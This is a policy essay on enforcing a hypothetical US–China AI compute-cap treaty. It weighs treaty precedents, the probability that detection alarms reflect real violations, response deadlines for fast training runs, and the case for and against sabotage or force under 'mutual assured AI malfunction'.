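Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalized for missing its target. It gave the required year's notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the commitment period. The environment minister said staying in would have meant buying about C$14 billion of foreign emissions credits. But the government had given up on the target years earlier, and it also complained that the treaty did not limit emissions from the United States or China. The penalty was one reason to leave,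 but perhaps not the main one.

The same treaty had a smaller penalty that worked better. In April 2008 its enforcement branch suspended Greece from emissions trading because the country's system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece fixed the system and regained its trading rights that November. The repair cost little compared with the value of those rights. Under an AI treaty, a requirement to keep a chip registry would resemble Greece's case, while a cap on the largest training runs would be closer to Canada's.

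### New START

When neither party to a treaty can outvote or overpower the other, the usual penalty for a violation is that the other party stops meeting its own obligations. The United States did this under New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sharing data. In March the United States withheld the detailed figures on its forces that it owed Russia twice a year. In June it stopped notifying Russia about the status and location of its missiles and launchers and sharing technical data from missile tests, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Washington called these steps lawful countermeasures and said it would reverse them if Russia complied.

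Russia did not. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but Wasil and colleagues point out that the loss of inspections and data made this harder to confirm. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The American response was proportionate, and it kept the United States from revealing its forces while Russia hid its own. But it seems to have achieved nothing as pressure. Russia had already decided that it could do without the inspections, so it had more or less accepted losing the American data.

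Withholding data and inspections in response to a violation would be worse for AI than for nuclear arms. After the nuclear data exchange stopped, each side kept a rough idea of what the other had because satellites can count missile silos, but satellites can't see what a data centre is training. If the United States answered a Chinese violation by closing its own laboratories to inspectors, both governments would soon be guessing at each other's AI capabilities, and each would have reason to guess high. It would be safer to keep monitoring and withhold something else, such as trade.

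### Trade retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has come closest to penalising the largest economies in an orderly way. If a country loses a case and does not change its policy, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators set a limit that matches the harm. In 2019 they allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus, and in 2020 they allowed the European Union to put tariffs on about $4 billion of American trade a year over subsidies to Boeing.

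The injured country applies the tariffs at its own border, so the penalty requires no international force and, unlike the Iran sanctions, doesn't depend on other governments to carry it out.

Two disputes over American steel tariffs show what the system could do and what has happened to it. In 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs on steel. The United States lost the case in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. (American companies that used steel had also complained loudly, so retaliation was not the only pressure.)

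President Trump imposed steel tariffs in 2018 on grounds of national security. In December 2022 a WTO panel ruled for China in its challenge to the tariffs, and the United States appealed in January 2023. Nobody could hear the appeal because the United States had blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which since December 2019 has had fewer than the three members it needs to decide a case. A ruling under appeal does not become binding, so a losing state can now stop a case indefinitely by appealing.

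Some members, including China and the European Union but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The system therefore still works among countries that are willing to use it.

Even at its best, trade retaliation would suit an AI cap badly. First, 15 years passed between the American complaint about Airbus and the authorised tariffs, while an AI violation might be over in a week. Second, retaliatory tariffs are supposed to end when the losing state drops the offending policy, and they don't penalise it for the years before. That makes sense when the offence is a steel tariff, which does no more harm once a government removes it. But a secretly trained model remains useful after training stops, so an AI treaty would also need a penalty for past violations.

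### When the violator, or its friend, can block the penalty

If an agreement sent violations to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves. The MIRI draft has the same problem, because its council can act only when both countries agree.

Barring an accused state from voting would not stop its allies from vetoing sanctions. A voting bar would have failed in the cases above, where Russia and China protected Iran, North Korea and Syria, none of which had a veto. To prevent this, a treaty would have to remove the veto altogether, as the OPCW's members did when they wrote theirs. The UN Charter already has a limited voting bar, which members have mostly ignored. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling the dispute peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

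If a council's only members are the United States and China, and the accused cannot vote, the accuser decides alone. Reversed voting, in which a penalty applies unless the council votes to stop it, has the same problem. Members of a 15-seat council can form a coalition to stop a penalty, but in a council of two the accuser can prevent this by withholding its consent, so every accusation becomes a penalty. Either country would be foolish to sign such a treaty.

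Both remedies therefore depend on a neutral body to establish the facts first. A panel might have one member chosen by each country and three from elsewhere, and decide by majority. The penalty would then follow unless both countries agreed to waive it. Accepting that three foreigners could rule against them is a lot to ask of the two governments, but both accepted something similar when they joined the WTO.

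The treaty would also have to stop either country from keeping the panel's seats empty. The Appellate Body stopped working because its members' terms ran out, and the Iran committee is paralysed because nobody can agree on a chair. Leaving posts vacant is an easy way to defeat a penalty, and much less conspicuous than a veto. A treaty could name the panel's members and several substitutes from the start, keep them in office until their successors arrive, and let an outside official fill a vacancy after 20 days. The WTO has roughly this last rule for its lower panels, which still function.

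Even a perfect voting rule only determines whether a penalty is lawful, not whether countries will apply it. Snapback had the best voting rule of any case here, but two of the most important countries refused to apply the resulting penalties. Penalties for the United States or China should therefore be ones that the other can impose alone. Washington can cut off chip sales, and Beijing can withhold rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics, most of which China refines), though both measures can be expensive for the country that imposes them.

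### When the violator can leave

A strict penalty gives a violator a reason to withdraw from a treaty, so the other parties may be lenient to keep it in. In June 2025, as the European powers moved towards snapback, Iran warned that it might start leaving the NPT, according to IRNA's *Iran warns it may withdraw from N.P.T. if U.N. sanctions are reinstated* (2025). Iran was still a party in November 2026, so the threat may have been partly a bluff. The Board's long delay before reporting Iran suggests that its members worried about provoking a complete break.

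Ford writes that Goldschmidt, the former IAEA official who proposed automatic steps after a finding of noncompliance, accepted in 2020 that the NPT's exit clause makes it "impossible" to forbid withdrawal. Goldschmidt hoped instead that a Security Council resolution passed in advance would discourage violators from leaving. Ford remarks that the Council's inaction on this was not for "a lack of ideas".

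Under general treaty law, a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it withdrew. That would have mattered for North Korea if anyone had been able to enforce it. If the United States or China withdrew, this continuing responsibility could help justify countermeasures, but nobody could enforce it against either of them in court. MIRI's rule that a departing state must surrender or disable its chips would be similarly hard to enforce against them. Canada or Norway might comply, but a great power that has just decided it needs a more powerful AI model seems very unlikely to give up the chips it would use to train it.

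A notice period is more promising because it requires less. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, while MIRI's draft sets 12 months. Even four months of continued restraint would matter a good deal if a cheating state already had a data centre running, provided that inspectors stay and the cap still applies. If the inspectors suddenly lose access during those months, the other side at least knows what to prepare for. The treaty should also require a suspended notice period to restart from the beginning, so that no state can repeat North Korea's one-day exit.

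Finke warns against making exit too hard. A government that sees no lawful way out may cheat instead, and the other states would learn about it later. For them, an announced departure is usually better than a secret violation. The treaty should probably make leaving slow and visible, and save its harshest penalties for states that cheat while pretending to be members.

### Resuming development as a sanction

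If the other penalties fail, either country can respond to a violation by going back to training larger models. Unlike the Security Council's sanctions, this threat needs no vote and is easy to believe, because the injured country would probably want to do it anyway.

The threat that the other side will resume development would not deter the United States and China equally. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China cheats and the United States notices after two months, American developers can resume with most of their lead intact, and China may have gained very little. If the United States cheats, China resumes from seven months behind, and the American government may decide that it can accept that. So the threat is weakest against whichever country is ahead, which is also the country with the best chance of turning a violation into a lasting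 advantage.

Carrying out the threat would also harm everyone else. The main reason for a cap would be that larger models are dangerous whoever trains them, so a country that retaliates by training one adds to the danger it signed the treaty to avoid. A retaliatory tariff is costly too, but it does not carry that kind of risk.

Proportionate responses, like those the WTO allows, would steadily loosen the treaty, even though they look fair. Suppose China exceeded a cap of 10^24 FLOP by 2 × 10^23, and the United States were then allowed to do the same. If the allowance rose by that amount after each violation, and there was one every three months, the effective cap after two years would be 10^24 + 8 × (2 × 10^23) = 2.6 × 10^24, and the treaty would have lost most of its force.

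It is better to resume development only after a violation has already defeated the purpose of the cap. For smaller violations, the injured country could stop selling chips or cloud services, or take a larger share of the next permitted training runs so that total computing stayed the same.

### What evidence would settle the question

In 2003, President George W. Bush lifted US steel tariffs after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union threatened to retaliate. This suggests that treaty sanctions can work against a powerful state, but almost every case since then suggests otherwise. Neither side can cite a case in which a great power accepted a heavy penalty on a matter it considered vital to its security. One such case would be stronger evidence than another dozen involving small countries.

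Iran may provide some evidence on reversed voting. Researchers could compare its trade in banned goods with countries that treat the UN sanctions as in force and with countries that don't, before and after September 2025. If trade with the first group fell and trade with the second did not make up for it, snapback achieved something despite Russia and China, but it did not if Iran simply bought the same goods elsewhere. The war that began in February 2026 has disrupted all trade, so figures from the first few months after September 2025 would be the most useful.

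Researchers could look across many treaties at states that received a formal finding against them, and check whether they left more often where penalties were stricter or notice periods shorter. A simple comparison would be misleading because countries consider the penalties when deciding which treaties to join, but it might still show how common Canada's response is.

The United States and China could test more directly whether they would accept rulings against them by letting a neutral panel settle disputes over something minor, such as late chip inventories, with a modest trade penalty for the loser. If each country lost a few cases, accepted the penalties and stayed in the arrangement, a panel with power over larger violations would seem more realistic. There would be little point in asking a country to accept a ruling on a secret training run if it had refused a penalty over a late inventory.

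## How certain a finding must be and how fast a response must come

Waiting improves the evidence of a violation, but it also gives the violator time to finish. More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 and the first UN sanctions. By then inspectors knew much more about Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had also learned to enrich uranium. This trade-off is harder for AI, because a prohibited training run can be over in days and closing the site afterwards does not undo the training.

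### What one alarm is worth

In a hypothetical monitoring system that runs 10,000 checks a year, 1% of the checks involve a real violation. The system raises an alarm on 90% of the violations and, by mistake, on 2% of the innocent cases. (Nobody has measured the real figures.) The 100 violations produce 90 alarms and the 9,900 innocent cases produce 198, so a single alarm has about a 31% chance (90 in 288) of being real.

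A second, equally accurate and independent test of those 288 cases would raise an alarm in 81 of the 90 real violations and about 4 of the 198 innocent cases. A case flagged by both tests has about a 95% chance of being a violation. If the second test raises no alarm, the chance is about 4%.

The same calculation in odds is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.90}{0.02}$$

so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 45. They start at 1 to 99, rise to about 0.45 to 1, and then to about 20 to 1.

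The meaning of an alarm depends as much on how likely a government already thought cheating was as on the sensor's accuracy. A government that put the chance of cheating at 10% would raise its estimate to 83% after one alarm, while a government that started at 0.1% would raise its estimate to only 4%. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on a sensor's accuracy and still disagree in good faith about what its alarm means.

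Some detection methods also pick up many innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can draw a similar steady load. An alarm from electricity records alone would therefore justify little more than a closer look at the building.

### When two alarms are really one

The increase from 31% to 95% assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of the innocent cases that set off the first test also set off the second for the same reason, such as both tests relying on the same out-of-date record of how many chips the site holds. The second test would then raise an alarm in about 101 of the 198 innocent cases, and the chance of a violation after two alarms would be only 45%.

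Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. But the layers overlap in places. The network taps and the sensors would both probably need small trusted computing clusters to analyse their data, so one faulty analysis could affect both. A whistleblower and an interviewee may have heard the same office rumour, and an intelligence agency's informant may be the person who also called the treaty's hotline. If the agency keeps its source secret, it is hard for others to notice that both reports came from one person.

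### Iraq

In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and cited four human sources. A presidential commission later found that nearly all of the American information about the laboratories had come from one of them, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence was handling Curveball and had given the Americans very little direct access to him. Nine months before the speech, American military intelligence had labelled another of the four sources a fabricator, but the claims stayed in circulation.

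Analysts' starting estimates were also a problem. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, so many analysts were nearly certain of a violation before they saw anything new. Someone who starts at 80% reaches more than 99% after one alarm of the quality described above. But if two independent searches would each find a violation 90% of the time, and both find nothing, the estimate should fall from 80% to 29% after the first search and to 4% after the second.

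UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had visited more than 400 sites by the following March. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. American officials tended to treat the lack of finds as evidence that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, and the invasion began less than two weeks after Blix spoke. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

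Waiting would have added little danger, since Iraq had no weapons under development. Even if it had, inspectors visiting its sites would have made them difficult to finish. Waiting was therefore safer than it looked. An AI treaty should try to make waiting similarly safe by pausing the suspected activity, so that investigators can take their time.

### South Korea

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a little uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s, and that it had declared neither. The laser experiments produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to 77%. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, more than 100,000 times that amount, as enough for a bomb. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

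The facts in this case were hardly in doubt. That November the IAEA's Board called the failure to report a serious concern, but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. It noted that the quantities were small, that South Korea had cooperated, and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued.

The Board's decision not to make a formal finding against South Korea looks right as a judgement of the danger, since by 2008 the IAEA was satisfied that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was less good as a precedent, because Iran's case was before the same Board, and Iran could complain that an American ally had been treated leniently. The Board could have made a formal finding with no penalty, as it had for Libya earlier in 2004. That would have been better because it would have recorded that South Korea broke the rule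 and that the breach was minor.

An AI treaty will need the same option. If a university admits to an undeclared run well under the cap, the compliance body can be certain of the violation and still have no good reason to impose sanctions.

### A standard of proof for each step

How sure to be before acting depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *C* be the harm from acting against an innocent state, and *L* the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting makes sense when the probability of a violation, *v*, satisfies

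$$v > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Switching off 10,000 H100 chips for three days costs about $1.4 million in lost computing, at the rental price that Baker and colleagues use. If stopping a real violation is worth $100 million, the pause makes sense whenever the chance of a violation is above about 1.4%, and one alarm is more than enough. If wrongful sanctions would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for imposing them is 91%. One alarm falls well short of that, but two independent alarms just exceed it.

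The formula is dangerous because each government chooses its own *L*. A government that believes a violation could lead to human extinction will set *L* so high that the threshold for any response falls almost to zero, and a rumour would justify an air strike. This is a good reason to write the standards into the treaty, which requires the parties to agree on them before anyone is frightened.

| Response | Harm if the suspect is innocent | Reasonable standard | In the example |
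|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Some staff time | Any unexplained discrepancy | Less than one alarm |
| Short pause | Lost computing, which money can repay | A plausible suspicion and a need for haste | One alarm, 31% |
| Publication | A bad name that no correction fully repairs | Strong evidence from separate sources, after the accused has replied | Two independent alarms, 95% |
| Sanctions | Large losses for the target and for those imposing them | A formal finding by people who have tested the evidence | Two independent alarms and an inspection |

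Courts already work roughly like this. The International Court of Justice can order a state to stop doing something before it decides the case, if the other side's claim is plausible and the damage might be irreparable. For charges of exceptional gravity, it requires "fully conclusive" evidence.

If sanctions required an inspection first, a guilty state would have a reason to refuse the inspection. A refusal should therefore count towards the finding of a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

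### Seventy hours

In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would pass the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days (70 hours, at the 990 teraFLOP per second per chip that If Anyone Builds It gives). The draft's deadlines add up to six days even if the Council decides instantly.

| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Computation after six days |
|---|---|---|
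| 16 | 5 years | 3 × 10^21 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 2 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 2 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2 × 10^25 |

Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping states would wait for a ruling before using force. By this calculation, the deadlines are short enough only if the cluster has fewer than about 5,000 chips and someone reports the run as soon as it begins.

Besides setting deadlines, the draft requires every group of more than 16 chips to be kept in a monitored building, and a group of 16 would need five years to reach the cap. The deadlines apply when that protection has failed.

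A higher cap would give governments more time to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the same 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach 10^27. But a higher cap would also permit more powerful models, so governments worried about those models would prefer a low cap, even though it leaves them less time.

### Three ways to gain time

Continuous monitoring detects violations sooner. Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, making detection several times faster raises the cost by about the same factor. They add that the extra speed is worth little if officials then spend days discussing the result. If a government takes two days to answer a question, cutting detection time from six hours to one barely helps, and the money would be better spent on staff who can answer at night.

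Approval in advance helps too. The MIRI draft requires it for runs above 10^22 FLOP, a level that 10,000 chips reach in about 42 minutes. An unapproved run is therefore a violation almost from the start, and inspectors can act long before it gets near the cap. (The draft also lists remote deactivation among the possible tools, so that the Council could disable chips whose compliance nobody can verify.)

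A precautionary pause halts a suspected run while the investigation continues. In the example above, a three-day pause after every alarm would affect 198 innocent operators a year and cost them about $285 million if each had 10,000 chips. Pausing only after the second test would reduce the cost to about $6 million, but the run would continue until that test was complete. For a large cluster, pausing after the first alarm is worth the higher cost. A fund paid for by all parties could compensate operators whom the investigators clear, which would also make it easier for an innocent government to agree to a pause.

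Someone has to be able to order a pause quickly. The If Anyone Builds It version lets the Director-General tighten the training limits immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A pause could work the same way with a much shorter limit, perhaps five days.

A provisional penalty is reversed if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. For example, the other parties might withhold a state's chip deliveries from the first alarm, then release them with compensation if the state is cleared or keep them if it is not. This is fairer than the partial penalties that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings, because an innocent state eventually gets its chips. Withholding deliveries does not stop a run already under way on chips the state owns, so it can support a pause but not replace one.

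### Skipping steps

A strict ladder, in which each step must be completed before the next begins, always gives the suspect a chance to explain and keeps a nervous government from jumping straight to punishment. Iraq is the obvious argument for this approach, but the 70 hours is the argument against it.

The disagreement narrows if the treaty distinguishes between reversible and irreversible responses. A council could order a pause after a single alarm, because a mistaken pause would at worst cost money. Sanctions and publication should wait for stronger evidence, however grave the suspected violation. Its gravity is a reason to stop the chips sooner, but doesn't make the suspect more likely to be guilty.

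A state's refusal to pause is also evidence of a violation. If 80% of guilty states but only 5% of innocent ones would refuse a short, compensated pause, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by 16 and raises the probability of guilt from 31% after a single alarm to 88%. An innocent state might still refuse because the cluster runs a hospital system or a missile defence, so the treaty should list such exceptions and require on-site inspectors instead of a pause.

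None of this works against a government that refuses the pause, ignores the sanctions and keeps training AI models. How to respond to such a government is the most disputed question in this field.

### The case for force and for sabotage

Scher and colleagues keep force as a last resort because they expect some governments to wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and think only the threat of force will restrain those governments. States would probably use force anyway if they felt threatened enough, so the draft openly sets conditions for it, in the hope of making the threat clearer and its misuse less likely.

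Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related proposal in 2025 that does not need a treaty. They expect a state to sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens its survival, first with covert operations and cyberattacks and ultimately with attacks on data centres. Each side would know that the other could sabotage its bid for dominance, so neither would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

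*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) emphasises that the deterrence it defends includes an escalation ladder. States would begin with mild interference to signal unease and make clear what would provoke a harsher response. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to get rivals to accept inspections, which could then replace some of the spying.

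### Whether it would be legal

The UN Charter prohibits force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike.

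Training a model is not an armed attack, and it is hard to call training an imminent attack when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. The MIRI draft invokes self-defence, and its parties also promise not to treat protective actions as aggression. That promise might help between parties, but it cannot bind a country that never joined, and the draft allows force against such countries too. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

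Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the real aggressor, and that sabotage to prevent this is self-defence. They expect the norms to change once governments understand the danger. That prediction may be right, but by making it they concede that present law is against them. The legal objection is weaker against covert cyber operations than against missiles, because lawyers disagree about how much damage a cyber operation must do before it counts as force.

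### Whether the attacker would be right

Two independent alarms put the probability of a violation at 95%. If states launched strikes at that level of certainty, about 4 of every 85 would hit an innocent state. Nobody would knowingly adopt a bombing policy with that error rate.

It would be hard to do even that well from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that a great power would recognise the critical threshold before its rival reached it. Capabilities are harder to judge than compute. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a foreign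 intelligence service has to judge this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that threatening sabotage gives states leverage to demand better information. The first point is fair, but the second is circular, as the MIRI essay points out, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, so it would need the better information before making the threat.

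They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. Nobody has published exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet the threat still seems to deter such attacks. But everyone would notice an attack on a power grid. If a laboratory hands a little more of its research to AI each month, no single event alerts its rivals, and they may disagree among themselves about whether anything has happened.

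### Whether it would lead to war

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes what China might do if the United States were about to build superintelligence alone. The options escalate from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes and then to nuclear explosions high above the United States. Data centres are closely tied to economic and military power, so the United States might see an attack on one as broader than China intended.

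Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. This treats them as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show how many conditions must be met.

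The usual reply is that an attacker would start with something milder than missiles, and each small attack would give the other side a chance to stop. Delaney adds that building data centres in remote places would reduce deaths and the risk of escalation. But developers may learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "dangerously unstable". The paper still credits mutual deterrence with slowing both sides, which a race would not do.

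Sabotage may also fail to achieve much. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. It also describes war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects and both continued more slowly. A more basic problem, according to RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. As in Iklé's wager, a cheat then has little to lose by trying.

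Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an ambitious state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That makes sabotage useful for delaying the state and learning what it intends, which is a more modest claim than that sabotage would deter it.

Much of the argument depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, while according to the MIRI essay, it could plausibly happen too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. If it takes a year, there is time for a second test, an inspection and a round of sanctions, so nobody needs to skip to sabotage. If it takes two weeks, even a graduated campaign of sabotage would be too slow. Sabotage makes most sense somewhere in between, but nobody knows whether the actual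 duration falls in that range.

Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as an example of protective action, but this most recent precedent is discouraging. The strikes damaged the plants, but inspectors then lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for well over a year. A strike on a data centre could similarly destroy the chips and end inspections, while a copy of the model might survive elsewhere.

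Force is a believable threat against a small country with one large data centre and no powerful allies. Between the United States and China, threatening force is close to threatening nuclear war, and either government would probably be right to doubt that the other would carry it out. For those two countries, the treaty has to rely on detecting a violation early enough that a pause is still sufficient.

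The MIRI essay reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory. It recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where other states can see a violation and still have time to stop it.

### Measuring error rates and response times

Real figures could replace the 90% and the 2% fairly soon. A test site could run a mixture of permitted and prohibited workloads while analysts, who don't know which is which, try to tell them apart. If they accuse none of 150 innocent workloads, the testers can be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent workloads, again with no accusations. Detecting 30 violations in a row would support a detection rate of at least 90%.

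Testing whether two detection systems make mistakes independently takes a larger trial, in which both are run on the same innocent workloads. If each has a 2% false-alarm rate and their mistakes are unrelated, both should flag the same workload about 0.4 times in 1,000. If half of their mistakes share a cause, this should happen about 10 times in 1,000, so a thousand workloads would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

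Some sources of error, such as random memory errors, already look manageable. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between one and thirty of these errors per billion hours of device operation. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 chips running for three days would be unlikely to have even one, so they should rarely make an honest operator look guilty.

Daley wants governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to run such tests together before negotiating positions harden. They would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to test for, disclose who funded the tests, and repeat each other's work. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before those methods were written into the test-ban treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing.

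Response times would be even easier to test. The two governments could send each other an unannounced practice alarm and record how long it took someone to acknowledge it, someone else to explain it, and inspectors to reach the gate. They would have little experience to draw on, because the MIRI draft copies the challenge inspection procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and according to Baker and colleagues, nobody has ever conducted a challenge inspection under that treaty.

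The 1% rate of violations is the hardest number to estimate. Laboratory exercises can't show how often states will cheat, and inspections of suspicious cases will give too high a figure. The treaty's agency could reserve some inspections for randomly chosen declared sites. If 300 of these inspections found no violations, the rate of violations that inspectors can detect at declared sites would probably be below 1%. The rate at undeclared sites, which governments worry about most, would remain a guess.
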